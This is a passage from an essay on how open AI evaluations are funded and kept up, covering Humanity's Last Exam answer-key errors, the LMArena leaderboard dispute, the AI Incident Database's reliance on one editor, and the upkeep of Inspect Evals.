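If insecurity is the problem, longer funding is the obvious remedy. In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a residency that supports researchers for six to 24 months, depending on the track. It is too new to have results, but MATS could help show whether insecurity or the stakes cause more of the strain by asking residents about sleep, guilt and burnout at the start and every few months afterwards. If insecurity is the main cause, people with two years of funding should feel better than they did on short grants, then worse as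 the end approaches. The end date should make little difference if the main cause is the stakes.

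## Can open evaluations depend on volunteers?

An open evaluation needs people to write its test questions and maintain its code and records. Some projects also collect small contributions, such as votes between two chatbots' answers or reports of accidents. Volunteers have supplied plenty of questions, votes and reports, but maintenance has depended much more on paid staff and a few very productive individuals. Writing a question is a one-time task, while maintenance takes regular work from the same few people or trained replacements. A researcher on a three-month fellowship, for example, can write a good question but can't promise to keep the test working for years.

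### A thousand authors and a five-minute check

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very hard questions, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to everyone with an accepted question. About 1,950 of the 2,500 questions therefore earned their writers no money.

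Each question first went to several leading AI models and advanced only if they failed to answer it. Authors made about 70,000 attempts, and some 13,000 questions stumped the models. Experts reviewed these in two rounds, first suggesting improvements and then helping the organisers decide which to keep. The final 2,500 are 19% of the questions reviewed and under 4% of the attempts. Rejection on that scale would be ruinous for Wikipedia, but it did little harm here because the test would be no worse if every author had written two or three questions and never returned.

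Checking the questions was much harder than collecting them. Reviewers didn't have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. At five minutes each, checking 13,000 questions once takes about 1,080 hours. At an hour each, it would take 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

Requiring the models to fail also made wrong answer keys more common among the questions that reached the reviewers. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key. A model would rarely give the same wrong answer, so nearly all 2,100 would reach the reviewers. If the models failed on 16% of the sound questions, about 10,900 of those would reach the reviewers too. Wrong keys would then make up about 16% of the questions reviewed, more than five times their original share.

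FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, later concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In the organisers' own check, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rose to 25% if one expert's objection was enough, so much of the gap between the two teams' figures comes from how they counted disputes.

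Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, were stricter. In *HLE-Verified*, they accepted only 668 questions, or 27%, as originally released, repaired another 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. The other 73% did not necessarily have wrong answers, because the team also counted ambiguous wording as a flaw and put doubtful cases in the unsettled group.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the corrections. Some of that gain may be artificial, because the team used models' answers to help find suspicious questions. This method works well for finding answer keys that unfairly mark models wrong, but it tends to miss wrong keys that models happen to match. Alibaba also makes AI models, so it benefits when models score higher.

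Alibaba's staff and outside experts did this work, rather than the thousand people who wrote the questions. The original organisers had also run a bug bounty that rewarded people for reporting errors, and started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

BIG-bench, a collaborative test from 2022, tried to stay current by accepting new tasks from anyone. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), reviewers judged submissions on ten criteria, and the organisers called BIG-bench a "living benchmark". It attracted 450 authors from 132 institutions, who wrote 204 tasks (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

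BIG-bench still became outdated quickly. OpenAI accidentally mixed parts of it into GPT-4's training data and so couldn't use it to evaluate the model, as *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports. Other researchers had selected 23 tasks on which no model beat the average human, calling the set BIG-Bench Hard. By early 2025, the best models had near-perfect scores on many of those tasks. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at Google, replaced these volunteer-written tasks with harder ones.

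### Free votes and a $3.1 billion company

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, asks much less of its contributors, who just vote for the better of two models' answers. To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses a standard statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

The site calculates the scores that best fit all the votes. A model has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same score, and a 64% chance if it leads by 100 points. It gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one, whereas a simple win rate would count both wins equally.

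Such a ranking can stay fairly accurate after losing many voters. A model's score is typically off by about six points through chance after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and by about nine after 1,500. The site also doesn't need the same people to return. In 2025 it had a million visitors a month, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*, many of whom probably came for free access to the models.

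The main controversy has been over how AI companies could use the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Picking the best of several versions can inflate a score through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and each has 500 votes, the luckiest will score about 31 points above its true level on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the boost is only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it vanishes as new votes arrive. Both figures are plausible, because luck matters less when each version has more votes.

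New votes don't remove every advantage. A company may pick the version that best pleases voters, perhaps through flattery or attractive formatting, and that version will keep winning. LMArena thinks it is good that companies can use the site to find their best models. Simon Willison was disappointed with LMArena's initial response because it didn't address the hidden scores. If a company tests dozens of versions and the public sees only one result, outsiders can't tell how many versions were tested.

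The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data that visitors provide. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about 20% of it, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to Singh and colleagues. Much of the dispute was about definitions, because Singh and colleagues gave a separate figure of 8.9% for fully open-source models. Adding that to the 29.7% gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

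Arena data may be valuable for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained mostly on Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related test, compared with 23.5% for a model trained without it. LMArena pointed out that the test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Many of the critics worked at Cohere, whose own models are on the leaderboard.

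"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly stopped appearing in LMArena's comparisons, though the site listed only 47 as retired. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a model's developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would also label the model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

By then the university project had become a business. It incorporated in April 2025, according to *Arena (AI platform)*. Constantin reported that every major AI lab used the leaderboard and that paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year (*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

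Visitors to Arena still vote for free. People who come to try the newest models have little reason to mind, but those who vote to support independent research may. If companies on the leaderboard are also paying customers, Arena has a reason not to upset them, and more votes would not change that.

### One editor and 902 incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, such as self-driving car accidents and deepfake fraud. Anyone can submit a report. The database contained more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025).

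Submitting a news story to the AI Incident Database is quick, but filing it takes longer. An editor has to decide whether the story describes a new incident or adds to an existing one, since the database's rules treat a second article about the same event as another report. For a new incident, the editor also has to find out when the harm first occurred and who developed the system. One volunteer who moved from submitting reports to editing them told the database that this research could take a lot of time. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues found in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some cases stay unclear even after the research.

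The AI Incident Database lists only two incident editors. It credits one of them, lead editor Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for all anonymous contributors combined and 93 for the next named person. Atherton's share of all incidents is probably between half and about three quarters, depending on how much the database has grown since late 2025.

Although anyone can submit reports, the database is therefore largely one person's work. If Atherton stopped, people could still send in reports, and engineers from the Digital Safety Research Institute, which supports the project, could keep the website running. But the other editor, who is also the project's executive director, would have a much longer queue of reports to edit.

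### Keeping other people's tests running

Inspect Evals is a library of ready-made AI tests for Inspect, a free testing toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute launched the library in November 2024 with the non-profit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. *Announcing Inspect Evals*, by Allaire, describes the tests as community contributions. The library's maintainers spend much of their time on code that other people wrote.

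Governments rely on this work directly. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* confirms that many of the institute's tests of the most advanced models run on Inspect. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for donations from autumn 2025, names the library's users as AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, RAND and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the copy in the library. Naming such users helps an appeal for donations, but six AISI staff and two CAISI staff had also sent detailed complaints, which is good evidence that they used the library.

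Contributors praised the maintainers for fast, helpful reviews. One contributor proposed six changes, and the maintainers reviewed five of them within three working days. But most of the reviewers were paid. The appeal listed six people who would work a combined 109 to 133 hours a week, some of them alongside other jobs or a degree. The main senior engineer had joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and moved to a paid contract six months later.

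As more people contributed, the maintainers had more code to review. They asked AISI to raise its funding from 1.5 full-time posts to three, but budget cuts and a new tax requirement reduced it to 1.2. That would have given them only about two thirds of the engineering time they needed to meet their own response targets. They warned that most reviews and bug fixes might stop without new money.

Donors, including Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, covered the $50,000 gap. Hobbhahn thought a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. At its June 2026 rate, Arena took in $50,000 about every four and a half hours. Arena can charge for evaluating a particular model, whereas anyone can use Inspect Evals for free.

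In 2026 the Inspect Evals library became much less open to outside code. By May it had stopped accepting new tests, according to its *Technical Contribution Guide*. Anyone who wrote a new test had to keep the code themselves and list a link to it in a register. The library still welcomed bug fixes, which an AI system checked before a human reviewer did. Contributors could use AI to write code if a person reviewed and tested it, but they had to write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers did not want to talk to an unlabelled AI.

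By September, only people the maintainers had approved in advance could propose code changes. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) asks everyone else to report the problem and upload records of the failed test. The maintainers, who now work under the London non-profit Generality Labs, gave no public reason. AI-written code is a likely cause, given the rules they already had and what happened at curl. But a shortage of reviewers could have led to the same decision even if people had written all the code.

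The register reduces the maintainers' work but leaves each test dependent on its author. If a PhD student lists a test in 2026 and takes a job in 2027, nobody is then responsible for fixing it.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains an older tool, the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs many standard tests on language models. First-time contributors must sign a licence agreement, and EleutherAI asks them in the project's guidelines to run tests and describe their changes. An old count on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, shows 872 changes by 59 people, or about 15 each, though a much smaller group may have made most of them. The project's own description, copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists NVIDIA and Cohere among dozens of organisations that use the harness internally.

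### When a neglected test keeps giving scores

A neglected test can be worse than no test because it still produces a score for every new model, and the score looks current even if the test stopped working properly a year ago. This kind of neglect is harder to notice than in an encyclopedia article, which readers can often see is old.

A test can go wrong because models learn the answers. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) examined 13 tests and found that, for eight of them, more than half the items on average overlapped with the training data of Meta's first Llama model. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random 30%. It scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. A better model that can answer 68% and has memorised nothing will rank below it. A buyer who trusts this test will choose the worse model, when without any test they would have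 known to compare the models some other way.

Wrong answer keys also distort scores more as models improve. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that can answer 20% of the questions loses only about three points. A model that can answer all of them loses 15, and could score above 85% only by giving wrong answers. An error rate that hardly mattered when the test was new can therefore hide most of the difference between the best models a few years later.

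The code can break too. Users of Inspect Evals reported that updates to other software sometimes stopped a test from running and sometimes changed its results without anyone noticing. A crash is better because the user knows something is wrong. In OSWorld, a test of how well AI can use a computer, changes to websites broke part of the scoring and made models look 28% worse on tasks in Chrome.

Such an error can be dangerous in a safety test. Suppose a government institute calls for extra safeguards if a model completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The model is able to complete 60%, but a faulty tool makes a third of the tasks impossible, so it completes only 40%. The institute then concludes that the safeguards are unnecessary.

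Old tests still have some uses. A developer can compare two versions of a model trained on the same data, since any test answers in that data were available to both. Maintainers can also catch broken code cheaply by running one unchanged model every month, because a sudden change in its score must come from the test. To catch memorised answers, they need someone to write new questions, which must be kept private.

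In February 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, rescored 3,751 submissions to its Open LLM Leaderboard, which used EleutherAI's harness to rank openly available models. It did so after finding that the software had rejected correct answers to a mathematics test because of their formatting. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

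Hugging Face retired the leaderboard the following month. People can still quote its old scores, but it no longer produces new ones that look current. In a post on the company's site, a user called burtenshaw recommended several leaderboards that the community had built and maintained. The first was Chatbot Arena, which became a company a month later.
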